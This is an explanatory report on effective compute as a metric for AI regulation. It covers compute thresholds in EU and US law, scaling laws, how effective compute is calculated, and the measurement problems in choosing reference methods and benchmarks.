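# Effective compute as a regulatory metric for AI models: how it works, and the case for and against it

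## Why AI laws count training compute, and why a fixed number drifts

Effective compute measures how well an AI model performs by the amount of computation that a fixed, older training method would have needed to produce an equally good model. A company that finds a better way to train can raise its model's effective compute without buying more chips. AI companies have used the measure to decide when to test a new model for dangerous capabilities. Lawmakers have mostly relied on a simpler measure, the number of arithmetic operations the developer ran during training, and have written fixed thresholds into statute. The case for using effective compute in law starts from a weakness in those fixed thresholds.

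### Counting the operations

The AI models at issue are very large collections of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs data through the model and gradually adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Chip speed, by contrast, is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to how fast the car can go.

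Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a worked count for one Nvidia A100, a chip made for data centres. It can perform 312 trillion operations per second, and a week has 604,800 seconds:

312 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP

Ten thousand of these chips running at their rated speed for ten weeks would perform a hundred thousand times as many operations, or 1.9 × 10^25. That is above the European threshold (10^25) and well below the Californian one (10^26). No real training run reaches the rated speed on every chip. If the chips averaged 40 per cent of it, the total would be about 7.5 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold too. A developer can also calculate the total from the model's design and the amount of training data, and can therefore estimate it before training begins.

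Heim and Koessler estimate the hardware cost of a training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26. Their estimates use a rental price for newer chips that they call rather optimistic, and they leave out staff and preliminary experiments. They also report that the compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold every year since 2010.

### Loss, scaling laws and better methods

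Most of the operations have traditionally gone into pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The model's average error at this task is its loss, so lower is better. Developers usually measure it on text held back from training. When researchers plot loss against training compute, the points fall close to a smooth curve, called a scaling law. Developers can use this curve to forecast the loss of a large model from the results of small ones. The forecast assumes they divide compute sensibly between a bigger model and more data, since a badly balanced run wastes compute.

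Post-training follows pre-training. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of a particular task, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer's software rewards the model's better attempts. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Yet fine-tuning typically used around 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. They would therefore leave post-training out of the legal count. They also argue that researchers had fitted the scaling laws to pre-training alone, and that recounting for every fine-tuned version would burden many companies for little gain. EU lawmakers, by contrast, included fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data in their count. The argument for leaving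 post-training out was reasonable on the figures of 2024, but it weakens as developers devote a larger share of their compute to post-training.

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, give several examples in *Beyond FLOPs*, their critique of compute thresholds. A mixture-of-experts model sends each input through only some of its parts, which takes fewer operations than using all of them. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one and gets powerful capabilities with a fraction of the usual compute. Google DeepMind's Griffin design performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens, the word fragments into which developers split text.

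### The thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, or regulators presume that it applies. The European Union's AI Act uses the second kind. All providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, must meet some basic documentation and copyright requirements. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) lists model evaluations, adversarial testing, reports of serious incidents and cybersecurity protections, and Heim and Koessler add the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

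A model belongs to this upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can then contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so the threshold mainly determines who has the burden of proof.

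These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

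Pressure to change the number itself began earlier. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare their own firms. An internal Commission note listed a review among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. In early December 2026 the threshold was still 10^25.

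California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came into force in January 2026. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe the act's "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Every developer of such a model has safety and transparency duties. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a company-wide framework for handling frontier risks and transparency reports that summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, endorsed the bill and called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point", but warned that some powerful models might not be covered.

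New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The governor signed it in December 2025, and its safety and reporting duties begin in January 2027. Under S 6953-B, the 2025 bill text that Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite, the compute must also have cost more than $100 million. The bill also covers models that a developer has distilled from a model over both thresholds.

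The best-known federal compute threshold in the United States came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It was the first compute threshold in force anywhere. Companies had to tell the government about any model above 10^26 operations that they were training or planning to train, report how they were protecting its parameters from theft, and hand over the results of red-teaming, meaning tests in which people try to make the model do harm. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. A narrower Treasury rule has been in effect since 2 January 2025. It requires notification of certain American investments in Chinese AI developers if the system's training took more than 10^23 FLOP, and prohibits certain transactions above 10^25.

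Nobody has fully explained in public why Europe's threshold is a tenth of the American one. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that the aim is to capture the most advanced models of the day. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn complain that neither the EU nor the US explained how its figure followed from its aims.

### From compute to risk

AI laws count training compute because it is linked to risk. Heim and Koessler explain that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk.

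Loss is closely related to training compute, at least while methods stay the same, but capability is less closely related to loss. Smaller versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then scores jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives a model no credit for getting closer to the right answer. They may well be correct, but a regulator still needs to know when the model will start getting the answer right. On a few tasks, larger models have even done worse than smaller ones.

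Capability predicts risk even less well than compute predicts capability. The harm a model does depends on how many people want to misuse it and how skilled they are, whether it helps defenders as much as attackers, and how well institutions cope when something goes wrong. A count of operations measures none of these factors. Heim and Koessler, who defend the use of training compute as a regulatory metric, therefore call it a "very crude proxy" for risk.

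Their defence is that a crude proxy is good enough for an initial filter, which picks out the models that deserve closer scrutiny without deciding what safeguards they need. A cruder measure should trigger lighter and more reversible duties. Crossing a compute threshold might oblige a developer to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would then determine the safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, would also have capability tests trigger most safety measures, because direct estimates of risk, though better in principle, are still too unreliable. Regulators already use similar filters elsewhere. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform must assess its systemic risks once it has 45 million monthly users in the Union, although a user count doesn't measure what happens on the platform.

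Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn object that any such line will catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. They are right, but missing a dangerous model is the worse error. The developer of a harmless model above the line has to do some paperwork and testing, after which the regulator can leave the model alone, so a fair number of false alarms is acceptable in a filter. A dangerous model below the line may get no scrutiny at all, unless the law has another way to cover it, as the EU's does through designation.

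### Six features of a good metric

Heim and Koessler judge training compute by six features, and any rival measure has to face the same list.

1. It tracks risk, through the chain of correlations just described.
2. It is easy to measure. A developer can calculate it from the model's specifications or from records of hardware use, and the result is a single number that does not go out of date as a benchmark does.
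3. It is hard to circumvent. With a given set of methods, a developer who cuts the compute gets a weaker model, whereas a developer can often lower a score on a particular benchmark and keep the capability.
4. It is known before training and before deployment. Large runs need tens of thousands of chips and months of planning, so a regulator can ask for precautions, such as protection against theft, while the model is still in training.
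5. Outsiders can verify it. The company that supplies the computing power can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or its data.
6. It tracks cost. A model that takes ten times the compute costs roughly ten times as much to train, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

Training compute does worst on the first of these, and laws use it because of the other five. Of those five, verification is where practice lags furthest behind theory. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups complained in November that the most demanding duties in the EU still rest on what providers declare about themselves. The groups asked the Union to build the capacity to check claims about compute use.

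Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also dispute the third feature. They suggest that developers could avoid regulation by stopping just below the threshold or by switching to designs that need fewer operations. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer who stops short without changing its methods gets a less capable model. In a competitive market, that is a large sacrifice to avoid some reports. The switch to more efficient designs is harder to dismiss, but the law is unlikely to be its main cause. Such designs can save tens of millions of dollars on a single large training run, so developers would look for them even without a threshold.

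### The drift

That search undermines a fixed number. A scaling law describes one set of methods, and when the methods improve, the same number of operations produces a lower loss and a more capable model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months. At that rate, performance that once took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 two and a half years later. A new model trained with 10^25 FLOP would then be as capable as the one California's legislators had in mind, and as dangerous if misused. But it would be at a tenth of the state's threshold, so its developer would have no obligations for it, even without trying to evade the law. The capability that corresponds to a fixed threshold therefore rises every year, and the models that fall below it are misses, the more serious kind of error for a filter.

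Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold, but other changes are reasons to raise it. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years, which brings more and smaller developers over any fixed threshold. Experience may also show that models near the threshold are less dangerous than legislators feared. France and Germany were asking for a higher European threshold during the same years of algorithmic progress. Effective compute would adjust only for that progress, by counting a better method as if it were extra operations. Heim and Koessler list it among the metrics that track risk better than training compute does but are much harder to measure.

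## How effective compute is defined and calculated

Researchers developed effective compute to find out how much of AI's past improvement came from better methods and how much from more computation. A regulator would have to apply it to a single model.

### From image recognition to language models

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown compared how many operations it took to train later image-recognition models to the accuracy of AlexNet, a model from 2012. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1 per cent of images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, reached the same accuracy with 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass.

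This comparison holds performance at the level of the old model, so researchers can observe everything in it. Effective compute instead holds performance at the level of the new model, which the old method may never have reached. Hernandez and Brown defined it by imagining that researchers had scaled up the models of 2012 until they matched the systems of 2018. These researchers could use more compute, the larger models and datasets that go with it, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Hernandez and Brown had first thought of asking what an elite team from 2012 would have achieved with a huge amount of compute, but nobody could observe that.

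They then multiplied the growth in compute used for the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 (300,000-fold) by the improvement in efficiency at AlexNet's level over that period (25-fold), and found that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They called this estimate more speculative than the rest of their work. It assumes that the efficiency gain they measured on a small image classifier also applied to the largest systems of 2018, where they suspected the true gain was bigger.

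Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed how much depends on the level of performance at which one makes the comparison. They estimated that the compute needed for 60 per cent accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 per cent halved in less than a month. If the target is easy, extra compute soon brings the old models up to it, and better methods seem to matter little. If it is hard, the old models might need any amount of compute to get there, and better methods seem to explain everything. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore gave up the single target and fitted one statistical model to the results of many published classifiers. In their model, accuracy depends on an effective data budget and an effective compute budget, which on a logarithmic scale is

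effective compute budget = a + b × (year − 2012) + c × log(compute)

The ratio b/c gives the extra compute that would have improved accuracy as much as one year of better methods did.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied this approach to about 231 language models. They began with a scaling law that researchers at DeepMind had published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law after the model that came with it:

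L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that remains however large the model and its dataset become, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the dataset grows. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from experiments.

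Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow with the model's publication date Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

N_eff = N × exp(α′ × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × exp(β′ × (Y − Y₀))

The constants α′ and β′ are the yearly rates at which better methods stretch parameters and data. A newer model thus counts as if it were larger, and had read more text, than it really was. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so actual compute C is about 6ND. Effective compute is then about 6 × N_eff × D_eff, which simplifies to

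C_eff = C × exp((α′ + β′) × (Y − Y₀))

This calculation needs only the sum of the parameter and data rates, which Ho and colleagues could estimate more clearly than either rate separately. When they refitted the model to resampled data, a high estimate for parameters came with a low estimate for data, and neither was statistically significant alone. The sum corresponds to a doubling of effective compute about every eight months.

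This formula adjusts for better methods only by publication date, so two models with the same size, data and month of publication get the same effective compute, even if one developer used excellent methods and the other used poor ones. That is acceptable in a history of the whole field, but a regulator cannot use the formula to decide whether a particular model falls under a law, because that requires measuring the model itself.

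### Relative to what

Heim and Koessler call effective compute a relative metric, and people have used at least three different points of comparison.

The historical studies compare models with the methods of a past year. Ho and colleagues multiply a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms by a millionfold increase in actual compute, and conclude that effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold after 2014. But researchers in 2014 used many methods, some much better than others, so "the methods of 2014" is an average rather than a specific method that someone could run again.

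A named model is a more definite reference point. Heim and Koessler give the example "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss", where test loss is the loss on held-back text. They explain this as meaning that matching GPT-4's loss would have taken four times as much compute without the better methods. A model that matched GPT-4 with a quarter of the compute would fit this description, though it would predict text no better than GPT-4 does. But the same phrase could also describe a model so good that GPT-4's own methods would need four times GPT-4's compute to match it. The 4 measures efficiency in the first case and performance in the second. A legal threshold would need to use the performance meaning and state it explicitly.

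A company can also compare a new model with its own earlier recipe, meaning the design, data and training settings of a previous generation. Heim and Koessler think the measure is best suited to internal use, since the company already has the tools and access it needs. But when each company uses its own recipe as the baseline, outsiders can't directly compare their figures. If one company's old recipe was better than its rival's, 10^25 effective FLOP on its scale means a better model than 10^25 on the rival's.

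### The calculation

With a reference method in hand, the calculation has five steps.

1. Fix the reference method in full: the model's design, the training data, the rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters.
2. Train models of several sizes with this method and fit its scaling law, f_ref, which gives performance as a function of training compute.
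3. Measure the new model's performance, P, on the same test.
4. Find the compute at which the reference curve reaches P. This is the model's effective compute: C_eff = f_ref⁻¹(P).
5. Divide by the compute the developer actually used, C, to get the efficiency multiplier: C_eff / C.

The details of the first step can change the result severalfold. Hernandez and Brown found that lowering the learning rate smoothly, instead of in sudden drops, often raised the efficiency they measured by a factor of two to four. Ho and colleagues calculated the effect of changing only the rule for dividing compute, from the one OpenAI researchers recommended in 2020 to the Chinchilla rule. The change reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and about 4 for models the size of Google's PaLM.

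The calculation uses actual compute only in the last step. Effective compute is therefore a performance score expressed in FLOP, and a developer that misreported its training compute would change the multiplier but not the effective compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a real reference curve in the form that the fourth step requires. Solving the Chinchilla law for compute, they obtain

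compute = 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5

On this curve, a loss of 2.00 corresponds to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP and a loss of 1.90 to about 1.4 × 10^24, so lowering the loss by 5 per cent takes more than twelve times the compute.

An invented example with rounder numbers shows the whole procedure. Suppose the reference method's scaling law is

loss above the floor = 0.40 × (C / 10^24)^−0.15

A company trains a new model with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP and measures a loss of 0.283 above the floor. With the same compute, the reference method would have got down only to about 0.349. To find how much compute the reference method needs for 0.283, one solves for C:

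C_eff = 10^24 × (0.40 / 0.283)^(1/0.15) ≈ 10^25 FLOP

The multiplier is 10^25 / (2.5 × 10^24), or 4. The new methods used a quarter of the operations that the old ones would have needed.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Effective compute describes a whole model. For a single technique, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to give the same improvement. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) applied this measure to techniques that developers add after the main training. They scored a model trained with compute C with and without the technique, then estimated the compute C′ at which a model without the technique would reach the higher score. The gain is C′/C. They note that the relation between compute and capability differs between model families, so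 the gain also depends on the family.

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results, which often gave only a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20, but the exact figure is unknown because Toolformer beat GPT-3 instead of matching it.

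A gain on one test does not necessarily carry over to others. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT on examples of people following instructions. Davidson and colleagues estimated that this produced a gain of a factor of over 3,900 for following instructions, but they found no gain on many other language tests.

A model's effective compute has to be calculated from the finished model, because the gains from different techniques overlap. Multiplying training compute by the separate gain from each technique can therefore overstate the total. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on small models. When they measured several techniques one at a time, the product of the gains was 21.7, but when they combined the techniques, the gain was only 7.9.

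A deeper difficulty, shown by the same experiments, is that the size of a gain can depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. They therefore treat the gain as a function of compute rather than a single number.

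*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) draws on their result to criticise the usual practice of dividing an index of capability by training compute and attributing the quotient to algorithms. Economists measure productivity similarly, as the growth in output that labour and capital do not explain. The paper offers an extreme alternative in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is smaller than A, better algorithms do not raise capability until the developer has more compute.

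When efficiency gains depend on scale, the choice of reference method can determine whether there appears to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers, all with the same mixture-of-experts design. The models' efficiency multiplier grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers. A regulator that kept the LSTM as its reference method would therefore record rapid algorithmic progress in years when developers had only bought more chips. This is a strong reason to choose a recent reference method and to write its date into the definition.

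### Small errors in loss, large errors in compute

Suppose the company in the invented example measures the loss 0.01 too high, at 0.293 above the floor. The same formula then gives about 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth less than before, and the multiplier falls from 4 to 3.2. If the company measures the loss 0.01 too low, effective compute is about 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a quarter too high. With a floor of 1.70, the model's total loss would be 1.983, so an error of half a per cent in the measured loss could move the estimate of effective compute well below or above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

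Two things magnify the error. First, most of the measured loss is the floor, so an error of 0.01 is half a per cent of the total but 3.5 per cent of the part above the floor. Second, the curve is flat. A large increase in compute lowers the loss only slightly, so a slight error in the loss produces a large error in the compute calculated from it. For small errors, the percentage error in effective compute is roughly the percentage error in the loss above the floor divided by the exponent of the scaling law. In the example the exponent is 0.15, so dividing by it multiplies the error by almost seven.

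Published exponents vary a good deal, and the same misreading costs more on the flatter curves:

| Reference curve | Exponent | Fall in effective compute if the loss above the floor reads 1% too high |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla law, as Gundlach and colleagues solve it | 0.154 | 6% |
| Transformer, Gundlach and colleagues' experiments | 0.093 | 10% |
| LSTM, Gundlach and colleagues' experiments | 0.067 | 14% |
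| Ho and colleagues' fit, which has no floor | about 0.05 | 18% |

Ho and colleagues found that the transformer lowers the loss above the floor by about 4.6 per cent at a given model size and amount of data. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, this small improvement was equivalent, by their estimate, to 7.2 times as much compute, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

The problem gets worse as models improve, because their loss gets closer to the floor and a fixed error becomes a larger share of the remaining gap. In the invented example, a model with an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP has a loss 0.142 above the floor. Measuring its loss as 0.01 too high would reduce the calculated effective compute by more than a third.

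The reference method also introduces errors. The original AlexNet made 90 passes through its training images, but after 62 it had already reached 78.8 per cent accuracy, about a third of a percentage point below the target. Hernandez and Brown calculated that if its developers had stopped there, the 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold. A badly tuned reference method also makes every new model look more efficient than it is. Gundlach and colleagues tested an LSTM with and without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With the dropout settings that researchers had recommended in 2017, the LSTM's loss was 6.5, and without dropout it was 5.9.

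### Beyond the end of the reference curve

This calculation assumes that the reference curve extends to the new model's performance. For the most advanced models it usually doesn't, because their developers use better methods and more compute than anyone spent on the old method. The new model therefore outperforms every existing reference model. Hernandez and Brown noted this problem in 2020 and suggested extrapolating the scaling law beyond the data to estimate the compute required for training runs too expensive to carry out.

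A small error in the slope matters more the further the curve is extended. Suppose the largest reference model in the invented example was trained with 10^24 FLOP, and the true exponent beyond that point is 0.14 instead of 0.15. If the fitted curve gives a model an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP, the correct figure is about 1.2 × 10^25. At 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times beyond the data, the correct figure is about 1.6 × 10^27.

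Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate much further. They fitted their curves to small training runs, mostly of around 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP, and extended them to 1.3 × 10^22, the scale of notable models in 2023. Their central estimate was that algorithms had become 3,360 times more efficient than the LSTM at that scale. Varying the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents by a quarter in either direction gave estimates from 485 to 35,860. The statistical margins on the exponents were at most 0.001 either way, but Gundlach and colleagues expect more of the uncertainty to come from tuning, data and the assumed floor.

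Ho and colleagues have been wary of extrapolating so far. When they plotted the combinations of model size and data that would match GPT-2 or Chinchilla, they cut the curves off at a thousand times the size of the real model or its dataset, because they considered anything further unreliable. They also warn that their 22,000-fold gain comes from extending a trend, and that no pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain.

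Effective compute is undefined if the reference method's performance levels off below that of the new model, because no amount of compute would close the gap. Even when it can be calculated, the result may not be very informative. Hernandez and Brown considered scaling up DQN, an early method for playing video games, until it played Go as well as DeepMind's AlphaGo. They thought it could easily need a thousand times as much compute or more. When a comparison gives only an astronomical number, they recommend looking at the scaling curve itself.

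One remedy is to train larger reference models. Heim and Koessler estimate that each would cost millions or tens of millions of dollars, and few people would want to use the resulting model because its methods would be outdated. Switching to a newer reference method is cheaper if a developer has already trained large models with it. But figures based on the older method then need converting, and a single conversion factor works only if the newer method's gain over the older one is the same at every scale.

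A regulator can, however, apply a legal threshold without measuring a model's exact effective compute. To decide whether a model exceeds 10^25 effective FLOP, the regulator only has to know how well the reference method performs at 10^25. If someone has trained that reference model, any new model that outperforms it is over the threshold, whether its effective compute is 3 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^27. Regulators can avoid extrapolating as long as the threshold stays within the range where reference models exist.

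## Which performance measure effective compute is tied to

Researchers can tie effective compute to a loss, a score on one test or a combination of many tests, and the choice can change a model's effective compute more than tenfold. The choice matters most for models that get much of their ability from post-training, because post-training improves some abilities a great deal and others hardly at all.

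### One model, several answers

OpenAI's o1, from 2024, is a reasoning model, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, compared o1-high (o1 set to reason at length) with GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, in a 2025 essay with writers from Google DeepMind. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1-high 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. On MATH Level 5, a set of high-school competition problems, GPT-4o scored 50 per cent and o1-high 95 per cent.

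The scores are measurements, but the rest of the comparison relies on estimates. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1-high on GPT-4o, and guesses that the reasoning training took less than 10 per cent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. It also claims that using the same compute for more pre-training would have barely changed the scores. Nobody outside OpenAI could test this, but it is plausible because, on the Chinchilla curve, 10 per cent more compute narrows the gap between the loss and its floor by only about 1.5 per cent.

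R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a cleaner before-and-after comparison. It scored 10 per cent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, at the start of reinforcement learning and 71 per cent after 8,000 steps. Those steps took about a fifth as much compute as the pre-training.

In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Epoch AI converted gains of this kind into compute. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, and used it to calculate a compute-equivalent gain of about 9 on GPQA Diamond. Estimates for other tests and other pairs of models ranged from 1 to 100, with about 10 in the middle. The estimates may be too low because the later GPT models also had better methods, so some of the improvement along the curve came from those methods rather than from more compute.

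The reasoning models did no better than the ordinary ones on about a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models. They were little better at writing fiction or at GeoBench, a test of guessing where a photograph was taken.

Suppose a base model has an effective compute of 2 × 10^24 FLOP on every measure, and its developer gives it reasoning training with the same effects. Its effective compute rises to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP when measured by science questions, which is above the 10^25 figure in the EU's AI Act. It stays at about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of that figure, when measured by photographs.

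### Loss

Most research on scaling uses loss on text held back from training. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, so it registers small improvements, and measuring it takes little compute. For *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Epoch AI could compare training techniques on a version of GPT-2 with only about 165 million parameters by measuring loss on a collection of web pages.

Heim and Koessler object that loss may be a poor guide to a model's effects in the real world. Loss does reflect better pre-training methods, which a count of operations ignores, but a regulator who used it would otherwise have a measure much like training compute, so the name "effective compute" may overstate the difference. A more serious problem is that loss fails to account for post-training.

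To measure loss, a tester gives the model an existing passage and checks how much probability it assigned to each next word. A reasoning model does better on science questions because it can write out intermediate steps and start again after a mistake, but it writes nothing in a test of loss. Reasoning training also rewards correct answers, so it will not necessarily improve the model's prediction of ordinary text and could even make it worse. A developer could therefore raise a model's science score from 48 to 77 per cent while its loss, and any effective compute calculated from it, stayed about the same.

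This gap grows as developers shift compute to post-training. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Reasoning training could not sustain that pace for long after catching up, but by then it would account for much of the total.

Loss also depends on the text. Davidson and colleagues examined a 2021 experiment that gave small language models a way to look up similar passages while predicting. On one collection of text, Wikitext103, the smallest enhanced model outperformed an ordinary model 43 times its size. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so the gain in compute was also at least 43-fold. On C4, a collection of web pages, the gains were 8-fold and 17-fold for two sizes of model, and on a third collection there was almost no gain. A legal definition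 that mentioned only "test loss" would not settle which of these gains to use. It would also have to specify the unit, since developers split text into tokens in different ways and loss per token is not comparable between them.

### Single benchmarks and dangerous capabilities

A benchmark can test something much closer to what people use a model for, but only over a limited range of difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points out that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is substantially better. At the easy end, o1-high and its successor o3-high would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

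Scores near the top of a test can't be converted reliably into effective compute. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. On the standard S-shaped curve, the horizontal distance between 95 and 97 per cent is 6.6 times that between 50 and 52 per cent. Because the axis is logarithmic, if a two-point gain in the middle of the test corresponds to 1.2 times the compute, the same gain near the top corresponds to more than 3 times the compute. o1-high scored 95 per cent on MATH Level 5, so an effective compute calculated from that score would be little better than a guess. Mistakes in the questions add to the uncertainty, since even a perfect model would then score less than 100 per cent and nobody knows exactly how much less.

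Benchmark scores can stay near zero over a wide range of compute and then jump, as GPT-3's did in arithmetic. Effective compute is hard to estimate from near-zero scores, but the estimate is precise where the curve is steep, because each score there corresponds to a narrow range of compute. However, most benchmarks saturate within a few years and some within months, so a law that named one might come into force after the test had stopped being useful. Developers can also train for a test they know about.

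Capability evaluations in fields such as biology and hacking are closest to what regulators worry about, but older models may score zero on a dangerous task, which leaves no reference curve for the calculation. The newer the ability, the less likely it is that a curve exists. Davidson and colleagues had this problem with scaffolding, which is software that breaks a job into steps and passes them between copies of a model. Researchers had used scaffolding to get GPT-4 to plan and carry out chemical syntheses. For many such cases, Davidson and colleagues gave no compute-equivalent gain because the model could not do the task without scaffolding, so there was no baseline performance to scale up.

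Low scores are also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. Heim and Koessler note that testers can rarely prove a capability is absent, because they may have failed to bring it out.

### What the tester allows

How much of a model's ability a tester brings out depends on several decisions that researchers have not settled. One is which checkpoint, or saved copy of the model from some point in training, to test. A copy from the end of pre-training lacks any ability that later training in reasoning would add. The released copy has that ability, but the company may also have trained it to refuse dangerous requests, so it can score lower than its knowledge warrants. People outside the company can also improve a model after its release, often cheaply. Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers introduce protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level, to leave room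 for later improvements.

Their 2023 survey also shows how much prompts, tools and extra computation mattered for models at the time, though they placed little confidence in any single figure.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Putting solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on a set of language tests, about 2 on two others | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | about 9 on school mathematics, less on some other tests | up to 10 times |
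| Having a specially trained copy of the model pick the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |
| Running the model in a program that tests and revises its code | over 10 on a coding test | about 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on clean scientific text, then taking a majority vote | over 2,000 on two mathematics tests, over 6 on two science tests | over 64 times for mathematics, over 16 for science |

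These figures are out of date. Developers have since trained models to reason step by step, so prompting for it adds less, and Davidson and colleagues already found smaller gains from such prompts in newer models. But three of the five techniques don't change the model's parameters, so a tester who allows them gets a higher effective compute for the same model.

Heim and Koessler list prompting among the points on which there is no agreement. Testers may or may not show the model examples before asking a question, and a slight change of wording can change the output a lot. Tools raise the same difficulty. Epoch AI found that o3 did significantly better with tools than without.

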